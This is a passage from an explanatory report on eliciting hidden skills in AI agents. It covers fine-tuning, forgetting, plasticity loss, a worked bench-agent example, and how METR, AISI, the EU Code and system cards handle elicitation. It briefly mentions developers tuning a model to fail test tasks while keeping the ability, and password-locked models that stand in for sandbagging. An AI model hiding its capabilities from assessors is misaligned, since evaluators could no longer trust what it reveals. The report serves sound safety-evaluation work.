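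In the training curve, this problem appears as a flat line at the starting level, but a flat line can also come before a sudden improvement. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a language model on programming problems that it had never solved in repeated attempts. The first stage rewarded the model for each test that its program passed, which raised its rate of complete solutions above zero but not above 1%. The second stage rewarded only complete solutions, and the rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more training steps before it rose sharply. The model eventually solved nearly all the problems when it had several attempts at each. If the second stage had stopped at step 400, the result would have been recorded as a failure. The model may have learned a new skill rather than revealed a hidden one, but a hidden skill that an agent seldom uses could produce the same curve.

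Average reward can also hide a lack of successes. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model with 14 billion weights trained to repair software bugs. Training was stable, with an average reward of about 0.20 near the start and 0.18 at the end. But only about 5% of the model's attempts passed any test, and it got no better at fixing bugs. A curve of the number of complete successes would have shown the problem more clearly than a curve of average reward.

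### Skills that fade before the agent can use them

Fine-tuning can also destroy the skill an assessor is looking for. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) studies tasks in which an agent must get through an early stage before it can use a skill it already has. At first the agent practises only the early stage. Each update changes weights that the later skill also depends on, and the agent doesn't reach the later stage often enough for reward to correct the damage.

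One of their toy examples uses a model with only two weights. The agent walks right along a line to fetch an apple, then left to carry it home. It receives an observation o, which is −c on the way out and c on the way back, and it steps right with probability

σ(w·o + b).

Suppose c = 1 and the agent was pre-trained only on the way back, where it should go left. It could have learned to go left in two ways, shown here with invented numbers.

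| Weights | Steps right on the way out | Steps right on the way back |
|---|---|---|
| w = −3, b = 0 | 95% | 5% |
| w = 0, b = −3 | 5% | 5% |
| w = 0, b = 3 | 95% | 95% |

With the weights in the top row, the agent can already do the whole task. With those in the middle row, it can walk home but not fetch the apple. If fine-tuning teaches it to fetch the apple by raising b to 3, its weights become those in the bottom row, and it can no longer walk home. Wołczyk and colleagues found that the agent forgot more as they moved the apple further away, because it took longer to reach the stage where its old skill would earn a reward.

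They found the same problem in a simulated robot arm. The robot had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull out a peg and push another object around a wall in one episode. The pre-trained policy could do the last two stages but not the first two. During ordinary fine-tuning, its success rate on the wall stage fell to zero within 100,000 training steps, long before it could complete the earlier stages and reach the wall stage. It later relearned that stage slowly and in a different way.

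The fine-tuned robot did about as well on the whole task as one trained from scratch. The usual comparison with an untrained network would therefore have suggested that pre-training contributed nothing, even though the robot could already do half of the task before fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning can make an agent forget skills even if it has seen every stage of a game. In one experiment, an agent learned to play NetHack, which is set in a randomly generated dungeon, by imitating a strong hand-written program. It scored just over 5,000 points, but small errors in its imitation meant that it rarely left the first level. Ordinary fine-tuning gave it practice mainly on that level, and its score fell and did not recover. With an added method for preserving its existing skills, it scored over 10,000.

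Wołczyk and colleagues compared four such methods.

| Method | What it does during fine-tuning | Result in NetHack | Result on the robot task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarting | Keeps behaviour close to the original policy in situations the agent now meets | Best, over 10,000 points | Failed |
| Behavioural cloning | Keeps behaviour close to the original policy in situations from earlier training | Second best | Best, with all four stages completed in 80% of episodes |
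| Episodic memory | Mixes stored experience from earlier training into the new practice | Did not suit the learning algorithm | Second best |
| Elastic weight consolidation | Discourages changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier skills | Poor, and declined after some training | Third best |

Kickstarting resembles the penalty that helped OpenAI's Minecraft agent reach diamonds. It failed on the robot task because it held the robot to its original behaviour in every stage, including the first two, which the robot had never learned. Behavioural cloning held the robot to its original behaviour only in situations from the later stages, so the robot could learn the early stages freely.

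Forgetting is easy to miss in the overall score. The robot scored zero on the full task before fine-tuning, so its score could not drop when it lost its later skills. The researchers detected the loss by testing each stage separately. In NetHack, they let the original program play until it first reached a chosen level, saved the game, and had the agent play from there. They used 200 saved games for each level.

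These separate tests also showed that some agents with good overall scores had lost skills. Kickstarting gave the best NetHack score but had trouble preserving the agent's ability to solve the game's Sokoban puzzles, which the agent did not encounter early in fine-tuning. Behavioural cloning preserved this ability better because it kept training the agent on correct solutions.

Preserving old behaviour makes it harder for the agent to improve when that behaviour is poor. The assessor may also not know which situations contain the skill worth protecting. Larger networks still forgot in the experiments, but none of the networks tested had more than 1 billion weights, so the results do not show how serious forgetting is in the largest current models.

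### Networks that become slow to learn

Even if an agent keeps its old skills, its network may have lost plasticity, the ability to keep learning. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained image-recognition networks on a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell apart a new pair of things, such as cats and houses. The tasks did not become harder, so falling scores meant that the networks were learning less well. The networks classified up to 88% of test images correctly on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a linear network, a much simpler kind with no hidden layers, and some did worse.

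The same thing happened in reinforcement learning without any change of task. Over about 3 million time steps, a simulated ant-like robot learned to walk, but then it got worse. After 20 million steps, it failed in every episode. Most units in its network had become dormant, or almost never active, so their weights received almost no signal to learn from. The remaining units had become less varied, and the network's weights had grown steadily larger.

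Dohare and colleagues prevented most of this by resetting a few of the least-used units to random starting values throughout training and adding a small penalty on large weights. With this method, the ant kept improving for all 50 million steps. They add that a network may lose no plasticity over a small number of tasks. Fine-tuning can also succeed after long training, since the XLand agent, after 200 billion steps, still improved on every task tested.

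Huang, Qing and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of training before fine-tuning more directly in *Policy Plasticity Matters in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*. They trained copies of an agent on the same recordings of a simulated ant in a maze, for between 250,000 and 2 million steps. All the copies reached similar scores, but when they then practised in the maze itself, those with less pre-training improved more, and those with 1 million or 2 million steps hardly improved. An assessor who compared their elicitation gaps might have concluded that the less-trained copies had more hidden skill, although all the copies had learned from the same recordings.

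The copies with longer pre-training also had fewer active units, which fits with a loss of plasticity but does not prove that this loss caused the difference. Huang and colleagues tried to restore plasticity while keeping the agent's behaviour by training a new network to imitate the old one, leaving some of the new network's units at their random starting values until fine-tuning began. This raised the total score after fine-tuning on 16 tasks by 35% with one learning algorithm and by 20% with another. The score on one puzzle task rose from 25.3 to 98.6, but scores on a few other tasks fell. The new network started out behaving much like the old one, so most of the overall gain probably came from its greater ability to learn.

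*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that longer pre-training can similarly make language models less adaptable. Its theoretical analysis predicts that the effect is worst when the new task is poorly matched to the original training.

Lost plasticity can appear in a training curve as slow improvement that levels off early. A new network given the same training may overtake the old one, even on a task unrelated to the suspected skill. But according to *AltNet* (2025), the exact cause of plasticity loss is unknown, so researchers often judge a network's remaining plasticity by its performance. An assessor who does this can't tell lost plasticity from a missing skill, because both lead to poor performance after fine-tuning.

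Other faults can produce a similar curve. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) added random noise to simulated agents' observations and actions. In the hardest conditions, the main problem was unstable estimates of future reward rather than gradual loss of plasticity.

None of these plasticity experiments started with a skill known to be hidden. If the skill is already complete, bringing it out may take only a small change to the weights, which even an agent that learns slowly could make. Lost plasticity is therefore more likely to matter when the agent still has to combine several components.

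### What a failed attempt shows

Fine-tuning may miss a skill that is too closely tied to the setting where the agent learned it, as may have happened with shelter-building in hide-and-seek. It could also miss a skill if the model behaves in ways that undermine the training.

How much a failure should change an assessor's mind depends on two probabilities. Let m be the chance that fine-tuning fails even though the agent has the skill, and let a be the chance that it fails when the agent lacks the skill. A failure multiplies the odds that the agent has the skill by

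m/a.

Suppose the assessor initially thinks that the agent has a 50% chance of having the skill and that fine-tuning can't teach it within the budget, so a = 1. If m is one third, as in the sparse-reward example, a failure lowers that probability to 25%. If m is 5%, a failure lowers it to about 5%. When the same budget would often teach the skill to an agent that lacked it, a is smaller too, and a failure may be stronger evidence about the training than about the agent.

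Repeating the run helps if it failed through bad luck. In the sparse-reward example, three independent runs would all fail only about once in 27 times if the agent has the skill, so three failures would lower the probability that it has the skill from 50% to about 4%. Repetition helps much less with forgetting or lost plasticity, because every run starts from the same network and is likely to fail in the same way.

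Assessors rarely know m. They can estimate it by applying the same method to models with a deliberately locked skill, but the estimate will probably be too low. Greenblatt et al. and Taylor et al. both warn that locked skills may be easier to bring out than naturally hidden ones.

When fine-tuning fails to reveal a skill, the result directly shows only that the method used did not raise the agent's score above a certain level within the budget. Others with the same resources and no better method would probably also fail, but a good demonstration of the skill might let them succeed at once.

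Suppose the XLand agent had spent its 100 million steps of fine-tuning beside a wide chasm without ever receiving a reward. This would show that the agent was unlikely to learn to cross from reward alone in that many steps, but it would show very little about whether the agent could copy someone who laid an object across as a bridge. If the agent had instead crossed by chance several hundred times without getting any better at crossing, and could still carry objects and learn other tasks quickly, that would be much stronger evidence that it did not already know how to build a bridge.

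## How should an assessment look for latent skills?

Elicitation takes time and can miss a skill that is there, so an assessor needs a good reason to attempt it. The argument for making it a compulsory part of assessment has four premises:

1. An assessment should show what an agent could do for the people who will have access to it.
2. Some of those people can fine-tune the agent, change its goal or give it more attempts.
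3. They may then get far more out of it than its zero-shot score suggests.
4. Nobody can tell how much more from the zero-shot score alone.

If all four hold, an assessment should include elicitation, with a budget at least as large as those people could spend.

There is good evidence that a zero-shot score can be far too low. Half an hour of fine-tuning roughly doubled the XLand agent's average reward. The hide-and-seek agents gained only a little, but the argument depends only on a large gap being possible.

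The size of the gap is also hard to predict. Of OpenAI's three Minecraft networks, the smallest did best zero-shot, but the largest did best after fine-tuning on the house recordings. An assessor might skip elicitation and add a safety margin to the zero-shot score instead. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has measured how much later improvements add to a model's performance, so that others can make very rough estimates of such a margin. But it had to improve real models to get those numbers, and it warns that its choice of tasks may have exaggerated the effect.

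Some assessments are about how an agent usually performs, rather than the best it could do. Someone buying a robot to move boxes, for example, mainly needs to know how often it will drop one. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), written by government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, defines elicitation as bringing out a model's abilities to the level that matters for the question, which need not be the upper limit.

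How an assessment should look for latent skills depends most on who has access to the model. METR's elicitation guidelines (2024) list ways somebody might improve a model after testing. The developer might publish the weights, a thief might steal them, or an employee might modify them. Even if the weights are secure, many users may try many different prompts.

Suppose instead that a factory runs one frozen policy with one goal and clears its memory after every job. The owner would learn more from thousands of ordinary episodes under factory conditions than from fine-tuning. But the owner has to be sure the conditions will stay the same. If a software update retrains the policy, or the robot starts to keep its memory between jobs, the old score no longer applies.

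METR also gives a reason for elicitation that doesn't depend on later users. A developer could adjust a model to fail the particular tasks in a test while keeping most of the underlying ability. Active elicitation makes this cheating harder.

### Before the first test

In an invented example, a company has trained a generalist agent to follow written instructions at a simulated bench. In one held-out task, a cube lies at the bottom of a pipe that is too deep for the agent's gripper. The agent has to attach a loose hook to a rod and pull the cube out. It has trained on joining parts and on using ready-made hooks, but never on making a tool to reach something. In the first test, it pushes its gripper into the pipe until time runs out.

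The assessor starts by defining the skill as making a tool that the task needs without being told which tool to make. If the definition were only "making a hook", an agent that assembles a hook on request would pass.

The assessor next considers who might bring the skill out. The company's customers can write their own instructions, show the agent recordings and fine-tune it for an hour through an online service, but they cannot copy the weights. The assessor therefore sets a budget of 64 wordings of the instruction, 20 recorded demonstrations, 100,000 practice episodes for each network and ten days of an engineer's time. The assessor writes this budget down in advance to avoid stopping as soon as the result is convenient.

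The assessor also needs to keep some layouts of the bench for the final scores. According to the International Network, adjusting a test on the items that produce the reported result is one of the most common and consequential mistakes. The Network suggests studying two to five items closely, using 70–80% for adjustments and saving 20–30% for the end. Here, software generates 1,000 layouts. The assessor studies five, uses 795 for tuning and reserves 200. Each version of the agent attempts the reserved layouts only after the assessor has made every choice about that version.

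### Testing with frozen weights

With the original instruction, "Get the cube out of the pipe", the agent succeeds on none of the 200 layouts. The assessor watches some recordings of failures on the tuning layouts to check that the agent received the whole instruction and that the parts join properly, because a software fault in either would make every later comparison meaningless.

The assessor then adds a sentence to the goal: "You can use anything on the bench." The agent now succeeds on 7% of layouts. The added sentence doesn't say what to build, so most of the solution must have come from the agent.

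If a model fails because it lacks a fact that would help on tasks in general, such as how its tools work, METR similarly lets the evaluator supply it. If the model needs a hint specific to one task, METR counts the failure as a real limitation. Telling the agent to fix the hook to the rod would clearly be a task-specific hint.

More attempts help a little. When the agent keeps its memory and tries each layout three times, it succeeds on 13% of the third attempts. The assessor also runs the original instruction 3,000 times on the tuning layouts. The agent gets the cube out four times, three times by building the hook first and once by knocking the pipe over. So the original agent can produce the whole sequence of actions, but does so only about once in 1,000 episodes.

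Next, the assessor shows the agent a recording of someone building the hook on a different bench. Success rises to 55%. Because the recording contains the solution, this shows that the agent can copy the method, but not that it can think of the method without help. The result still belongs in the report, because customers could show the agent the same recording.

Finally, the assessor tests 64 wordings on 100 tuning layouts each and keeps the best: "Decide what you need and get it ready, then get the cube out of the pipe." With this instruction, the agent succeeds on 35% of the reserved layouts on the first attempt. The instruction prompts the agent to prepare but doesn't mention a tool.

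### Fine-tuning and controls

The assessor runs these tests before fine-tuning because they use fewer resources and may already answer the question. The assessor then fine-tunes a copy of the agent, which first imitates the 20 recordings and then practises for 100,000 episodes with the best instruction. The fine-tuned copy succeeds on 88% of the reserved layouts.

The company happens to have another agent whose training was just as long and varied but never involved joining parts. The assessor gives this restricted agent the same search over 64 wordings and the same fine-tuning. The assessor also fine-tunes an untrained network in the same way.

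| Agent and help given | Success on 200 layouts | 95% interval | Episodes used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent, original instruction | 0% | 0–2% | 200 |
| Told it can use anything on the bench | 7% | 4–11% | 200 |
| The same, on its third attempt | 13% | 9–18% | 600 |
| Shown how to build the hook | 55% | 48–62% | 200 |
| Best of 64 wordings | 35% | 29–42% | 6,600 |
| Fine-tuned | 88% | 83–92% | 100,200 |
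| Restricted agent, best of 64 wordings | 1% | 0–4% | 6,600 |
| Restricted agent, fine-tuned | 84% | 78–88% | 100,200 |
| Untrained network, fine-tuned | 3% | 1–6% | 100,200 |

The search over wordings suggests that the original agent has a latent skill. With frozen weights, its success rate rises from 0% to 35%, while the same search gets the restricted agent only to 1%, so the wordings don't supply the solution by themselves. The original agent may never have combined joining parts with reaching for things, but it could do so with its existing weights once it was instructed to prepare.

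The further rise to 88% suggests new learning, because the restricted agent, which had no experience of joining parts, reached 84% after fine-tuning. The difference of four percentage points could easily be chance (95% interval −3 to 11). If the assessor had compared the fine-tuned agent only with the untrained network, which scored 3%, its 88% would have looked like strong evidence of a hidden skill.

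Testing the agent on a different tool can show what the fine-tuning taught. In another set of layouts, the agent has to join two rods into a long pole. With the best wording, it succeeds on 33% of these before fine-tuning and 34% after, so fine-tuning evidently made it better at building hooks but not at making tools in general.

The company can now tell its customers that the agent fails with the plainest instruction, succeeds about a third of the time with a well-chosen one, and succeeds almost nine times in ten after an hour of fine-tuning. The elicitation gap is 35 points for someone who can only reword the instruction and 88 points for someone with the full budget.

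The intervals in the table account only for chance variation between test episodes. Another fine-tuning run might give quite different results, so the assessor should repeat the fine-tuning and report the results of every run. The engineer spent nine days on the work, mostly checking failures and setting up the controls.

### What current guidelines and rules require

METR's guidelines are the only ones of those compared here that explicitly ask for fine-tuning as a minimum. They tell evaluators to fine-tune a model at least enough to follow instructions, use tools and act as a competent agent. The evaluator then works through a development set of tasks and sorts the failures by how easily somebody could fix them:

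- A spurious failure has an easy fix that works on nearly every task. The model may refuse, for example, or a bug may cut off its instructions. The evaluator corrects such failures even in the final test.
- A real failure has no obvious fix, as when a model misunderstands a difficult technical idea. The evaluator tries to train it away or improve the surrounding software, using only the development tasks, and lets any that remain in the final test count.
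- A tradeoff has an easy fix that may cause trouble elsewhere. For example, a model may check every step so carefully that it runs out of time. The evaluator may treat it in either of these ways.

The evaluator can stop after dealing with every major kind of failure, or with the five most important if new ones keep appearing. Someone else can then read the recordings to check that the evaluator followed the rules.

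METR thus requires some general fine-tuning, but not a separate run for every skill. The agent's failure to make a hook would probably count as real, so an evaluator would have to try training or better software on similar development tasks. The guidelines include no comparison with a restricted agent or an untrained network. METR wants to know what others could get a model to do, regardless of where the skill came from. When METR published the guidelines, it had not yet carried out the whole method, and it described its advice as informed guesses.

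The UK's AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* focuses on how to run a sound experiment. It advises researchers to choose a suitable baseline, run a pilot study, keep test data out of the tuning and report failures as well as successes. The techniques it lists include better prompts, access to tools, choosing the best of several answers and having copies of a model criticise each other, but it does not list fine-tuning. The Institute also considers which techniques different kinds of attacker could use, given their skill and computing power.

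The International Network's 2026 guidance draws on this protocol. The guidance's elicitation practices cover prompts, the amount of reasoning a model does and similar settings, but again not fine-tuning. It formally covers only automatically marked tests of language models, not tests of agents, though it notes that many of the same practices apply to agent tests.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI, 2025) requires developers who sign it to use state-of-the-art elicitation and minimize the risk of missing a capability. It gives fine-tuning as one way to do this. Developers must also match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model. The Code doesn't require fine-tuning in every case, but if those people could fine-tune the model, a developer who only adjusts prompts would have trouble meeting this requirement.

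According to the European Commission, the Code's safety chapter concerns only the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models. These companies may also show by other means that they comply with the underlying law, and the Commission's enforcement begins on 2 August 2026 (*Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The chapter would be unlikely to apply to a simulated agent like XLand's.

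Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, gives an example of such an assessment. In one test, Anthropic measured how well a "helpful-only" variant, which had received less safety training, could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. The variant did better than Claude Opus 5 and slightly worse than Claude Mythos 5.1.

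A variant with less safety training is mainly useful for showing what a model would do if it didn't refuse. Reducing safety training doesn't give the model practice at tasks that it tries and fails, such as making a hook in the example of the agent at the bench.

| Document | What it asks for | Is fine-tuning required? |
|---|---|---|
| METR's guidelines | General fine-tuning, then fixing failures on development tasks | Yes, but not for each skill |
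| AI Security Institute's protocol | Careful experiments with prompts, tools and supporting software | Not among the listed techniques |
| International Network's guidance | Separate tuning and test items, with a record of every change | Not among the listed practices |
| EU Code of Practice | State-of-the-art elicitation that matches likely misusers | Named as an example, and hard to avoid if misusers could do it |
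| Claude Opus 5.5 system card | Reports Anthropic's own tests | Sets no rule, but one test used a variant with less safety training |

Companies differ greatly in how much they disclose about elicitation. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (November 2025) compared what eight developers had reported about one model each. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described some elicitation, while the table has "Not Mentioned" for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. Those five may have done work they did not publish. OpenAI reported custom training for GPT-5, including helpful-only variants, but did not specify which test scores came from models trained this way.

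An outside assessor may also lack the access that fine-tuning requires. METR thinks it could probably have improved its agents much more with access to the weights or a more flexible fine-tuning service. The Code requires developers to give assessors adequate access, including access to gradients where appropriate, which show how to change each weight. It also suggests allowing at least 20 working days for most tests and requires enough computing power to repeat them.

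### Does fine-tuning overstate what an agent can do now?

If an agent scored 0% on delivery and 88% after fine-tuning, publishing only the higher score could misrepresent it. The assessor can report both scores, along with the fine-tuning budget used to get from one to the other, and use controls to estimate how much of the gain was new learning.

Reporting both scores doesn't help much if a rule has a single threshold. If a regulator restricts any agent that succeeds at some dangerous task more than half the time, an agent like the one at the bench would pass or fail depending on which row of the table the regulator used. The rule therefore has to state the elicitation budget as well as the threshold. For an agent with published weights, the fine-tuned score is the sensible choice even if fine-tuning taught the whole skill, because anyone could repeat the training. But the fine-tuned score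 could cause a false alarm if the agent stays on the developer's computers and nobody else can retrain it.

### Is any budget enough?

No assessor can prove that a larger budget would reveal no further skills. METR accepts this and gives the example of another team that tries 100 strategies and finds one that greatly improves a model within a week. It asks evaluators to declare only that they know of no easy way to improve the model dramatically.

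That declaration is modest but checkable. METR suggests that another team later try to beat the score. If that team succeeds easily, the original assessor's next declaration deserves less trust. METR also suggests, as an option, trying the whole procedure on a password-locked model.

Fine-tuning can also get cheaper after the assessment. If the price of computing halves every two years, the same money buys four times as much fine-tuning after four years. A company can reassess an agent that it still controls and withdraw it if necessary. Because it can't do this with published weights, it should allow for much larger fine-tuning budgets when it first assesses them.

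### What about skills nobody has thought of?

An assessor can fine-tune an agent only for skills that someone has identified. Assessors can identify more skills by considering possible harms and working out which skills each would require, but their list will never be complete.

Broader tests catch some of the skills missing from an assessor's list. The *Safety Security Framework* (2025), METR's example of how a company could follow the EU Code, includes open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Assessors can also read the records of failed episodes. If an agent occasionally joins two parts for no apparent reason, they might add tool-making to the list.

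Fine-tuning for one skill unlocked others in only some of the password-locked models, so an assessor can't count on finding one hidden skill by training for another.

It may be more useful to measure how quickly an agent learns a varied sample of new tasks. The EU Code lists the ability to learn new tasks adaptively as a possible source of risk in its own right. An agent that learns most of the sample within an hour could probably learn many skills that nobody has listed. This measure gives a general warning about hidden skills, but it doesn't identify a particular one or show that it is absent.

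### How much would a long list cost?

Stooke and colleagues' fine-tuning took about half an hour per task on eight TPUs, Google's chips for running neural networks. At that rate, fine-tuning for 1,000 skills would take about 500 hours, or three weeks without a break. It would take 100 billion training steps, half as many as the XLand agent's final generation of training took.

If the assessor also fine-tunes a restricted agent and an untrained network as controls for every skill, and repeats each run three times, the total rises to 4,500 hours, or about six months on the same eight chips. More chips would shorten the wait but would not reduce the computing bill.

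People's time is probably the tighter limit. Even at one day per skill to design a task, check the scoring and read the failures, 1,000 skills would take an engineer over four working years. METR's procedure covers one set of tasks, with no separate fine-tuning for each skill, and METR hoped that a small, experienced team could carry it out within a month.

An assessor can reduce the work by trying rewordings and extra attempts on the whole list, then fine-tuning only for the skills that could do serious harm and a random sample of the rest. The sample gives some idea of what rewordings and extra attempts miss. If fine-tuning would reveal a large gap in at least 5% of 1,000 skills, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including one of them. Those 60 fine-tuning runs would take 30 hours.

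Even if the sample shows no hidden gaps, the other 940 skills may have them. If exactly one skill on the list has a hidden gap, the sample has a 94% chance of missing it, so each of the most dangerous skills needs its own fine-tuning run.
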